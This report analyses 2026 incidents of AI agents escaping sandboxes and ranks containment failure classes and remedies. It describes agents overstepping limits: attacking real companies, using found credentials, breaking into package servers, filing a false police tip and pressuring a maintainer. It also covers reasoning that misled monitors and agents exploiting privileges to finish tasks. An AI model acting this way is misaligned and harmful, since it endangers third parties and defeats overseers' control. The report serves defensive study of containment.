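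On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police online form. Its task was to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

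Haiku 4.5 was one of the weakest models on SandboxEscapeBench, so an agent doesn't have to be good at escaping to cause trouble if it has internet access. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### Whether these were escapes

News reports often described these incidents as escapes, as Chan (2026) did in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Irregular, however, told Reuters that the Meta case was not a "sandbox escape". Whether an incident counts as an escape depends on what the operator meant to allow and what the agent had to get past.

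| Incident | Access the operator intended | What the agents got past | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Packages from an internal server | Unknown flaws in that server | Broken barrier |
| Irregular's tests | None | No working barrier | Absent isolation |
| AISI's test | The whole internet, for tools | Nothing | Permitted access |
| Claude and the police form | Live websites | Nothing | Permitted access |

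The word "escape" clearly fits OpenAI's case but not AISI's, where the agents used access they were meant to have. The link-shortening cases fall in between, because Claude had permission to fetch web pages but got round a limit on how it could do so.

In Irregular's tests, Claude got onto the internet against Anthropic's intent, which counts as an escape under this report's definition. But the word is misleading about how it happened, because there was no working barrier for Claude to defeat and Anthropic found no sign that it had set out to leave.

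The models reached the internet by different routes, some of them indirect. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection. Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise. The research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own internet access, and the early Opus 4.6 was later found to have done the same. This was similar to the route through OpenAI's package server, except that breaking into the machines was the assignment. A check of the agent's own connection could easily have missed these indirect routes.

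### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July Anthropic judged its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (roughly, a model behaving in ways its developers don't want). The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude could arguably assume that whatever it found was part of the exercise, and it pursued only the flag.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system, but this never led it to stop. A belief that there was no internet can't explain an attack on a company that the model had recognised as real.

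Anthropic's researchers later replayed parts of the transcripts with changes to see what affected the models' behaviour. When they questioned Opus 4.7 during the attack, 89 per cent of its answers stated that the company was real and 75 per cent that it had permission to be there. In unaltered replays, it went on to interact with the company's site 69 per cent of the time. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A clear rule would therefore probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which partly supports the operational explanation. But the model raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

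Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse because it kept calling the internet a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. When the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say it was real, but did not clearly change what it did. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the server was on the public internet.

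By September Anthropic had revised its view. It now describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. In July it had stressed one of its more hopeful findings, that its newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, but the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point.

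AISI's test is also evidence against the July view. AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose, and Mythos 5 still attacked strangers, so the false statement in the prompts for Irregular's tests can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic thinks one of its training decisions contributed to the incident. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is legitimately blocked. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now calls that a mistake. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly describing the environment as fake, so the figures may not apply to real systems.

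The incidents needed both an open route to the internet and a model that would use it, so the operational and alignment explanations are compatible. The operator's failure matters more for containment, because a sealed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents however badly the model behaved. An operator can also test a network before a run much more reliably than it can test a model's judgement.

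The operators also made good behaviour unnecessarily hard. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up and could not. When researchers gave the research model a permitted way to end a broken task, the model used it in every replay that began at the point where it lost its target. These replays are better evidence than the Siren test that an exit would have helped, because they are based on a real incident, although they cover only part of it.

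### How long detection took

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | Network monitoring noticed unusual traffic | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic searched old transcripts | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Staff collected transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
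| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic found it in test logs | 72 days |

OpenAI and Meta have not said when their models ran in Irregular's environment. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the police tip on 28 September.

AISI was by far the fastest, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But it had no monitoring designed for the test itself. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm because an agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

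Anthropic had been monitoring its employees' use of coding agents, but it admits that this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It generally reviewed only a sample of the evaluation transcripts afterwards. Irregular adds that hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. An alarm for hacking would therefore be of little use, but that doesn't explain the lack of an alarm for internet traffic, since any such traffic from a supposedly sealed test is a sign that something is wrong.

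An agent's reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning contained repeated claims that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Auto mode, which did well on recordings from the Siren test, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic says that newer monitors, built after the incidents, reliably catch all of this behaviour.

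Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, but PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package.

Public disclosure took longer still in some cases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip. Willison notes that Google knew in July that its Gemini model had broken into three real companies' systems, but said so only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it saw no need to disclose the break-ins because the model did no harm and stopped each time it identified a company as real. Anthropic's replays suggest this is weak reassurance, because its own research model had also stopped, but usually carried on when researchers reran the same moment.

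## Which failures are most likely to recur with capable agents

Much of what went wrong in the 2026 incidents was familiar, including an open connection, a warning that led to no action, and a kernel flaw that was already public. Most documented compromises of isolated systems also used permitted routes, wrong settings or unpatched flaws. Agents search for such openings persistently and with little effort. Companies that run agents also create openings quickly, because they set up many short-lived environments that need outside tools. Failures in how isolation is operated are therefore likely to recur more often than failures in how it is built.

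The conclusion is probably right for most operators today. But it underrates zero-days, and it overlooks indirect paths, which are usually design flaws.

### What past compromises used

Of nine well-documented compromises by people or ordinary worms, seven were failures of operation: Slammer at Davis-Besse, agent.btz, the Japanese army's drives, Tesla's console, the ESXi attacks after the patch, and probably GoldenJackal's attacks on two victims. The other two, Stuxnet and the ESXi attacks before the patch, used zero-days.

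Incidents with agents divide in a similar way. Of the six that stand out, five were failures of operation: o1's use of an open management interface in 2024, the July 2026 escape through OpenAI's package server, the container escape at OpenAI on 19 July 2026, Irregular's tests and AISI's test. The exception was the May 2026 escape through OpenAI's package server.

This result depends partly on the rule for grouping incidents. Under that rule, the July escape counts as OpenAI's failure because the company had enough warning to prevent it, even though the agents also needed unknown flaws in the package server. If we count necessary causes instead, zero-days contributed to two of the nine older compromises and two of the six agent incidents, which are too few cases for the difference in shares to mean much.

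Verizon's annual study of data breaches has a much larger sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Attackers got in through software flaws in about 31 per cent of them and through stolen or misused credentials in 13 per cent, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026*. Most of those flaws were probably already public, because Google tracked only 90 zero-days in use during 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits*, 2026). But a single zero-day can affect many victims, so the exact share can't be calculated from these two figures. Verizon's data also mostly concern breaking into a network rather than out of a sandbox, so they are better evidence about patching than about containment.

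### How agents look for openings

There is strong evidence that agents search cheaply. Marchand and colleagues note that an uncontrolled agent could afford many attempts at the prices in SandboxEscapeBench.

Agents also find security weaknesses while doing routine tasks. OpenAI describes an agent that, during training, had to give a social media post a particular update time, which its interface had no way to set. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had root privileges, and used them to change the time. It then received a reward, which can reinforce this behavior.

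Some common restrictions are also easy to get around. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 real denylists, lists of commands that an agent may not run. A language model proposed ways round them, and 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Agents can also cross a boundary without attacking anything. Another study in the same review found that they took harmless actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1 per cent.

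Persistence varies more. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on ExploitGym, whereas GPT-5.2 usually stopped early in SandboxEscapeBench. OpenAI has since found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Running many agents offsets some of this reduction. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold cut would leave about seven, and only one needs to find a route and post it for the others.

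### How quickly agent operations create openings

The same training operation can produce both a security gap and an agent with a reason to look for it, though this is the least certain part of the argument. OpenAI says that security gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It also says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that agents can solve every task as intended. An agent that can't solve its task as intended has a reason to look for a gap.

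Agents may also add to the maintenance work. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) links AI coding tools to more work updating components and more security debt (weaknesses that developers have put off fixing).

None of this measures how often an agent's environment has an unsafe setting. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy. The best available figures are for ordinary Kubernetes files, where serious misconfigurations were uncommon in any single file.

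A sandbox's short life can also help the operator. If the operator builds each sandbox from a checked, freshly patched template and deletes it after the task, its configuration has little time to drift. But a mistake in the template will appear in every copy.

Drift probably matters more in the services around the sandboxes, which last longer. Earlier agents had left key material in the package server's cache, where deleting their sandboxes would not have removed it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the key material and used it to become administrators again.

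### Published cases as a biased sample

Nobody knows how many escapes have gone unreported. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, James Mickens, a computer scientist behind the Guillotine proposal, says the public can't tell whether such incidents have happened 100 times this year. Green says outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites.

The older record is probably biased towards the argument from history, because an escape through an unknown flaw is harder to detect than an open console. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its count may miss some zero-days that attackers used. But companies have little reason to disclose a misconfiguration that they fixed before anyone exploited it, so the record also misses many operational mistakes.

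The agent incidents have a different bias. Most come from a few AI companies and one government institute, and most happened in hacking tests with some safeguards turned off. The spreadsheet task at OpenAI and the false police tip are among the few that began with ordinary work. The incidents are good evidence that particular failures can happen, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its customer-service agent will try to leave its sandbox.

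### Outsiders with intent, insiders with a task

Most attackers in past containment failures first had to gain access to the system, whereas an agent starts with it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, therefore recommends treating an agent as an insider threat, stressing that "insider" refers to its access and capability, not its intent. The term covers both an agent that bypasses a control to finish its task and one that an attacker has turned against its operator.

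Stolen passwords and deceptive emails mostly help outsiders get in, so how often they appear in breach statistics is weak evidence about containment. Privileged containers, exposed management sockets and guest administrator rights matter more because an agent may have them from the start.

The comparison with a human insider is also imperfect, because a disloyal employee usually wants money or revenge, while the agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to complete a task. A broken task could therefore be enough to cause an escape attempt. Better instructions help, but they can't cover everything. Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that goals in human language are always underspecified, so there will always be some unwanted way to meet them.

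Unlike employees, agents can also run as hundreds of copies that try different routes at once and share whatever works. But they can't plug in a drive or carry one out of a building as an employee could, so they would have to persuade a person or hide something in the files that a person carries. SandboxEscapeBench excluded persuasion, but in AISI's test an agent tried to pressure a software maintainer and failed.

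### Whether zero-days will stay scarce

Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software used to require rare skills and a lot of time, so attackers had good reason to use easier methods. Prize money gives a rough idea of the cost. Rashidi reports that a 2026 hacking contest in Berlin paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, or about $27,600 each. The agent in the Trail of Bits test found several zero-days in about 12 hours.

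Models have quickly become better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. CyberGym uses known flaws, which are easier to find than new ones. But Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI.

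A reasonable objection is that attackers rarely exploit the flaws AI finds. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (July 2026) reported a similarly low share for flaws found with AI in general.

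Those figures are good evidence against claims that AI-found flaws have already caused a wave of attacks, but they don't reliably show what an agent in a sandbox will do, because it has fewer alternatives than a criminal. If the operator has closed every known opening, a new flaw may be the only way out. The agent in the Trail of Bits test didn't rely mostly on zero-days until the researcher had closed the easier routes.

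The argument from history therefore applies better to careless operators than to careful ones. As an operator improves its settings and patching, its total risk should fall, but zero-days will make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. That would reduce the danger from zero-days if they could also fix those flaws, but so far they have found many more than they have fixed.

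*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

The most detailed dispute concerns Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that began in April 2026 and lets partners use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. VulnCheck then compared two versions of Anthropic's public ledger:

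| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |

The ledger makes the gap between findings and fixes look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic itself reports. If a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco patches its own software, the fix doesn't appear. VulnCheck's 442 CVEs are more than twice the ledger's 217 fixes, which suggests that the ledger is behind on open-source software too. Many of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no person has checked, so dividing 217 by 37,966 doesn't give a repair rate.

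Even so, some projects don't have enough people to check and repair flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, says backlogs have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including curl's.

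Large companies can buy more patching capacity. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. They also mention November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggest that hurried patches were breaking systems.

AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably enough to do it alone. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complex flaws. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Both models had a low success rate and often repaired only part of the vulnerable code. Six hard flaws are a small sample, and newer models may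 do better, so the result mainly supports having experts review AI-written patches before they are installed.

After somebody writes a fix, operators still have to install it. Verizon found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in 2025. The organisations in its study, which numbered more than 13,000 according to CyberScoop, fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38 per cent. The incidents in Verizon's report happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so patching was already slowing down before Mythos appeared.

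Operators also have less time than before to respond to flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes it less useful to keep the details secret until a patch is ready. Fixes can also exist in a project's main code but be missing from the version people run. In the podcast *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the host says that finding such gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. In the Trail of Bits test, an agent used gaps like these to escape from a fully updated Debian machine.

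Containing an agent is a smaller problem than securing all software, because the operator mainly has to keep up with fixes for the kernel, the hypervisor or container runtime, and the services the agent can reach. Developers often fix flaws in kernels, hypervisors and container runtimes quickly. As with Zapscape, the delay before a fix reaches the operator's machine is probably a bigger problem than a lack of fixes.

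Wrong settings should be the easiest weaknesses for defenders to fix, because operators can correct them without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continuously use their own agents to test whether important protections still hold. AI companies can do this with their best models, but other operators may have trouble, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on it.

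### A ranking of failure classes

The ratings below are judgements, not calculated probabilities. "High" means a company running many capable agents should expect the failure within a year or so unless it takes specific precautions. "Medium" means it will probably happen to some such companies, and "low" means a case would be surprising. An asterisk marks a rating supported by at most two cases or tests involving agents.

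| Failure class | Cause | Record before agents | Evidence with agents | Likelihood of recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Wrong setting from the start | agent.btz; probably GoldenJackal; possibly Tesla | o1's test in 2024; probably Irregular's tests; the easier tasks in SandboxEscapeBench | High |
| Indirect paths | Usually a design flaw | Few clear cases, though Lampson described the problem in 1973 | OpenAI's package server and web cache; Vercel Sandbox; OpenAI's DNS case | High |
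| Patch lag | Drift, together with an implementation flaw | Davis-Besse; ESXi after the patch | OpenAI's kernel flaw on 19 July; the Trail of Bits test; known flaws in SandboxEscapeBench | High |
| Outdated threat judgement | Drift | The space shuttle, but no clear isolation case | AISI's test; probably OpenAI's decision on 27 June | High* |
| Zero-days | Implementation flaw | Stuxnet; ESXi before the patch | OpenAI's package server; the Trail of Bits test | Medium and rising* |
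| Undocumented connections | Misconfiguration or drift | Davis-Besse; an average of 11 links per industrial network in US assessments | Irregular's tests | Medium* |
| Media carried by people | Usually misconfiguration or drift | All 17 of ESET's frameworks; agent.btz; Japan's army | No published case | Low* |
| Physical and processor leakage | Usually a design flaw | Laboratory demonstrations | One unsuccessful attempt, in the Trail of Bits test | Low* |

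Misconfiguration ranks first among the failures likely to recur because the evidence for it is the broadest. It caused real compromises before agents existed, agents of modest ability can exploit it, and specialists still make such mistakes in their own tests.

Indirect paths out of a sandbox rank much higher here than the older record alone would justify. Outside attackers seldom needed them to escape, but an agent's operator often has to give it packages, web pages or other services. Careful operation would not necessarily remove the problem, since the May escape at OpenAI resulted from a flaw in how the containment was built.

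The low rating for carried media reflects how companies use agents more than how strong air gaps are. Most of the published incidents involved agents on connected networks, where they had easier routes. If more operators put agents behind air gaps, the long record of infected drives would become much more relevant.

Processor leakage could also become more likely to recur. Mickens and colleagues warned in 2025 that a rogue AI might study the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it. The agent in the Trail of Bits test found hardware leaks too unreliable to use, which is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only one model on one machine.

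New evidence could change each rating:

| Failure class | Finding that would change the rating |
|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Lower, if an audit of many working agent sandboxes found very few unsafe settings |
| Indirect paths | Lower, if companies traced every service their agents could reach and rarely found a way out |
| Patch lag | Lower, if operators of agents were installing fixes for kernels, hypervisors and permitted services within a day or two |
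| Outdated threat judgement | Lower, if dated records showed that most companies reassess their sandboxes before testing each stronger model |
| Zero-days | Higher, if agents repeatedly escaped from fully patched, stripped-down VMs; lower, if they usually failed against ordinary ones |
| Undocumented connections | Higher, if other contractors found similar open routes; lower, if thorough searches found none |
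| Media carried by people | Higher, if an agent got harmful code or hidden data across an air gap in files that a person carried |
| Physical and processor leakage | Higher, if an agent extracted a usable password or key from a host with normal protections on |

The rating for zero-days is the most likely to change soon, because other researchers could repeat the Trail of Bits test with more models and machines. The rating for outdated threat judgements will be harder to check because it depends on internal risk assessments, and neither OpenAI nor AISI has published one from before its incident.

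## Whether better isolation would be enough

No single remedy would prevent all the failures likely to recur, because each remedy addresses only some of the causes. Faster patching, for example, would not have closed the internet connection in Irregular's tests.

| Remedy | Failures it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a route instead of guarding it | Indirect paths, and unknown flaws in the service on that route | OpenAI tightened the rules on its package server on 5 and 6 July, and agents were online again on 8 July |
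| Independent layers | Zero-days, and mistakes confined to one layer | On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection by an agent that had already taken over its VM |
| Separate credentials | Design flaws that give many sandboxes the same access | Agents built their first message board with a shared credential, but managed without it in July |
| Fast patching | Patch lag | Fixes already existed for the flaws used at Davis-Besse and in the later ESXi attacks |
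| Exceptions that expire | Drift through forgotten exceptions | Possibly the consultant's line at Davis-Besse; no case with agents |
| Repeated checks | Misconfiguration, undocumented connections and drift | Irregular's tests had a route to the internet for about six months before anyone noticed |
| Authority to stop a run | Outdated threat judgements, and the damage from any other failure | OpenAI's run continued after the alert on 27 June, while AISI ended its runs within an hour |

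Most of this evidence comes from failures where the remedy was missing or came too late. A comparison between operators who used a remedy and those who didn't would be stronger evidence, but none of the organisations involved has published one.

### Removing routes and adding layers

In early July OpenAI tried to guard its package server better. After learning of the attack on Hugging Face, it began removing network routes instead. On 20 July it blocked the sandboxes' outbound traffic and their access to Artifactory, and it later removed Artifactory from the sandboxes completely. It also required every workload in that research environment to run in a small VM, 19 days after one of its engineers recommended small VMs in a public talk.

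Under the longer-term plan in OpenAI's August technical report, high-risk code must run in VM-based sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines. An agent that takes over its sandbox might be able to change the first layer, but the second should still work. These workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except one that provides cached web content for particular tasks. That exception needs the closest attention, because agents reached the internet through OpenAI's web cache in May.

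Two layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer lets through 1 attempt in 100. If their failures are unrelated, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if both layers use the same list of approved services and the list has a mistake, the second layer gives no protection against it. Even unrelated layers can fail if there are enough attempts. If 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, each tried 20 times, they would make 14,000 attempts and get through once or twice on average. The failure rate and the number of tries are invented, but the example illustrates why an operator also needs to notice failed attempts.

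Patching also gives operators more time. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent froze the out-of-date host after about an hour, but it worked for about 12 hours against the host with rebuilt software. That extra time helps only if someone is watching or the task ends before the agent succeeds.

Keeping credentials separate from an agent limits what it can do once it gets out. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the keys to its models outside the sandbox. Sandbox software that Willison helped release in November 2026 can do the same for other services. The agent's code runs without any real keys, so it can't post them on a message board. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the right key to each approved request.

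But the code can still do anything the key allows. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. In its example, a gym's agent could call only certain parts of a booking service, but it could act on anyone's reservation.

### Checks before a run and the power to stop it

AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests. Staff must now justify it, and the institute is building finer network controls into its simulated networks. The new rule addresses AISI's outdated judgement of the threat only if someone reconsiders the justification when a stronger model arrives. Making approvals expire with each new model would force that review. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described a similar misjudgement in *The Defender's Window*, writing that the Hugging Face incident showed the company had underestimated its models'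 real-world cyber capabilities.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for outside testers allow a connection to the model but no internet access by default, and require testers to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also let the model try to escape first, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anderson's panel warned that a failed attempt by a human team proves little. The same is true of a model's failed attempt, because hundreds of agents may later try for much longer.

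Anthropic also tells testers to confirm that each task is solvable, and AISI is adding similar checks. This removes one reason for an agent to look for a way out. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Checks of this kind do find problems. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and misconfigurations. But it also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms.

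Someone must also have the authority to act on a warning. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It has since built a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's new rule covers the most severe alerts from the systems that monitor its agents' reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The responders on 27 June knew that the activity was real and let it continue, so this rule would have reversed their decision if it had applied to that alert. According to OpenAI's report, staff decide whether to pause, and the company is still working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. Fortune (2026) instead describes the pause as automatic.

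Stopping early also leaves less to clean up. By 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 package repositories that the agents had used to communicate.

### Known practice, properly applied

Some security specialists think existing security practices would have been enough. Alderson says every specialist they know would have rejected OpenAI's sandbox design in review. Alderson also wants AI companies to run hacking tests only on clusters with no internet access. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes even an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped this way with the right tools. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

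Marc Brooker (2026), who helped write the Firecracker paper, argues more generally that an agent needs a strict layer of control outside itself that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. He thinks better training and instructions make an agent more useful but can't make it safe, because people build agents to solve problems flexibly and creatively.

Alderson argues that a fix that works 99.99 per cent of the time is still a vulnerability, because an attacker can keep trying. An attack on auto mode, Anthropic's automatic checker, supports this concern. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claims the attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In a few runs, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down the malicious program.

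The agent incidents mostly support this position, since five of the six main ones were operational failures. Operators could have sealed Irregular's tests or disconnected OpenAI's package server without any new technology. Ptacek's claim probably goes too far, because OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown flaws in that server. Ptacek made the claim in July, a month before OpenAI published its technical report.

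The harder problem is that this position assumes operators will apply the practice properly. Operators have known for decades that they should install patches and remove unneeded connections, and many still don't. If every failure counts as bad practice, no incident could prove the position wrong.

### Stronger designs than an ordinary VM

Trail of Bits, by contrast, argues that an ordinary VM exposes so much code to the agent that even a careful operator can't rely on it. The company recommends minimal VMs such as Firecracker, a version of Linux that receives updates quickly, and a fresh environment for each use, and suggests limiting how long an agent can work. Schneier on Security also says that containing an agent in an ordinary VM "won't work".

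That conclusion is reasonable for agents with strong hacking skills, but it rests on one researcher's test. The researcher accepts that the agent might also have escaped from Firecracker given more time. A time limit would therefore be a useful safeguard that is easy to add, as long as an agent can't leave notes that let the next one continue its work.

Guillotine, the hypervisor that Mickens and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes much further. It would have its own processor cores and check every request the model made to use a disk or network. Programmers would have to prove mathematically that the hypervisor's code was free of common errors.

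Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It works normally, under supervision |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity |
| Severed | It loses all its connections but stays powered on for inspection |
| Offline | The machines shut down and the cables are disconnected |
| Decapitation | Physical damage to the cables means that people must replace them before a restart |
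| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the machines |

Seven administrators would share control of the isolation. Any three could tighten it, but at least five would have to agree to loosen it. An operator could adopt that voting rule today without new hardware. At OpenAI, it might have led someone to question the restart on 7 July.

The rest of Guillotine is still a proposal, and it would make models more expensive to run. Mickens and colleagues therefore want governments to require it for dangerous models and to reduce the legal liability of companies that comply.

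Guillotine alone would not have solved OpenAI's problem. It is meant to isolate the machines that run a model after training, but OpenAI's agents first attacked the package server during training, from the sandboxes that held their tools. A model on a Guillotine machine could still escape through a connected package server unless the hypervisor recognised and blocked the harmful requests.

### An agent behind an air gap

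An air gap would have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, even though they found previously unknown flaws in the package server. Keirstead told The Stack that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a hardware data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. An inward-facing diode could deliver packages without giving an agent a network connection out.

An agent behind an air gap can do any work for which the operator can collect the materials in advance, such as looking for flaws in a particular program, analysing a fixed set of data or attacking a simulated network. It cannot browse the web, answer email or download a package that the operator did not include.

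Hacking tests suit an air gap especially well because their results can be very small. A pass or fail for each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks would fit into 113 bytes, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Researchers wanting to study the agents' behaviour could read the full transcripts inside the air-gapped network.

The main drawback of an air gap is that the model has to be inside it too. Anthropic's recommended sandbox is not air-gapped, because it keeps a connection to the model. An AI company could put its own model and the servers it needs behind the gap, but a customer who uses a model over the internet could not. Delayed patches would also be a risk, and a missing package could make a task impossible. Agents inside the gap could still find each other unless the operator separated their sandboxes.

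Even milder restrictions slow work down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work and temporarily slowed its testing while it introduced stricter controls.

This pressure would probably weaken an air gap through a series of reasonable requests. A team might ask for one missing package, then for a daily delivery, and then for a server that fetches packages automatically, which is roughly the arrangement that failed at OpenAI.

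Something similar has already happened with the access AI companies give their agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, because the more work agents can do, the more a company loses by not using them. Anthropic says the balance favours adoption if it can make the products safe. This example concerns permissions rather than air gaps, but the pressure is the kind Rasmussen described. Companies are therefore more likely to keep an air gap for occasional tests of dangerous abilities than for everyday work.

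### The model's own conduct

Anthropic argues that containment and monitoring can catch dangerous actions but don't address why a model takes them. To study one possible reason, it trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In cybersecurity simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. Another AI model simulated the result of every action, so the experiment tested what the models would try, not whether they would succeed.

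OpenAI's best evidence that models' conduct can improve is the hundredfold fall in attempts to compromise infrastructure under its production set-up. OpenAI says the rate "can" fall that far, so this may be the best result rather than a typical one. One passage of the report attributes the fall to ChatGPT's instructions and software. Another attributes a similar fall to those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary. Neither passage gives the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often the models would still attack.

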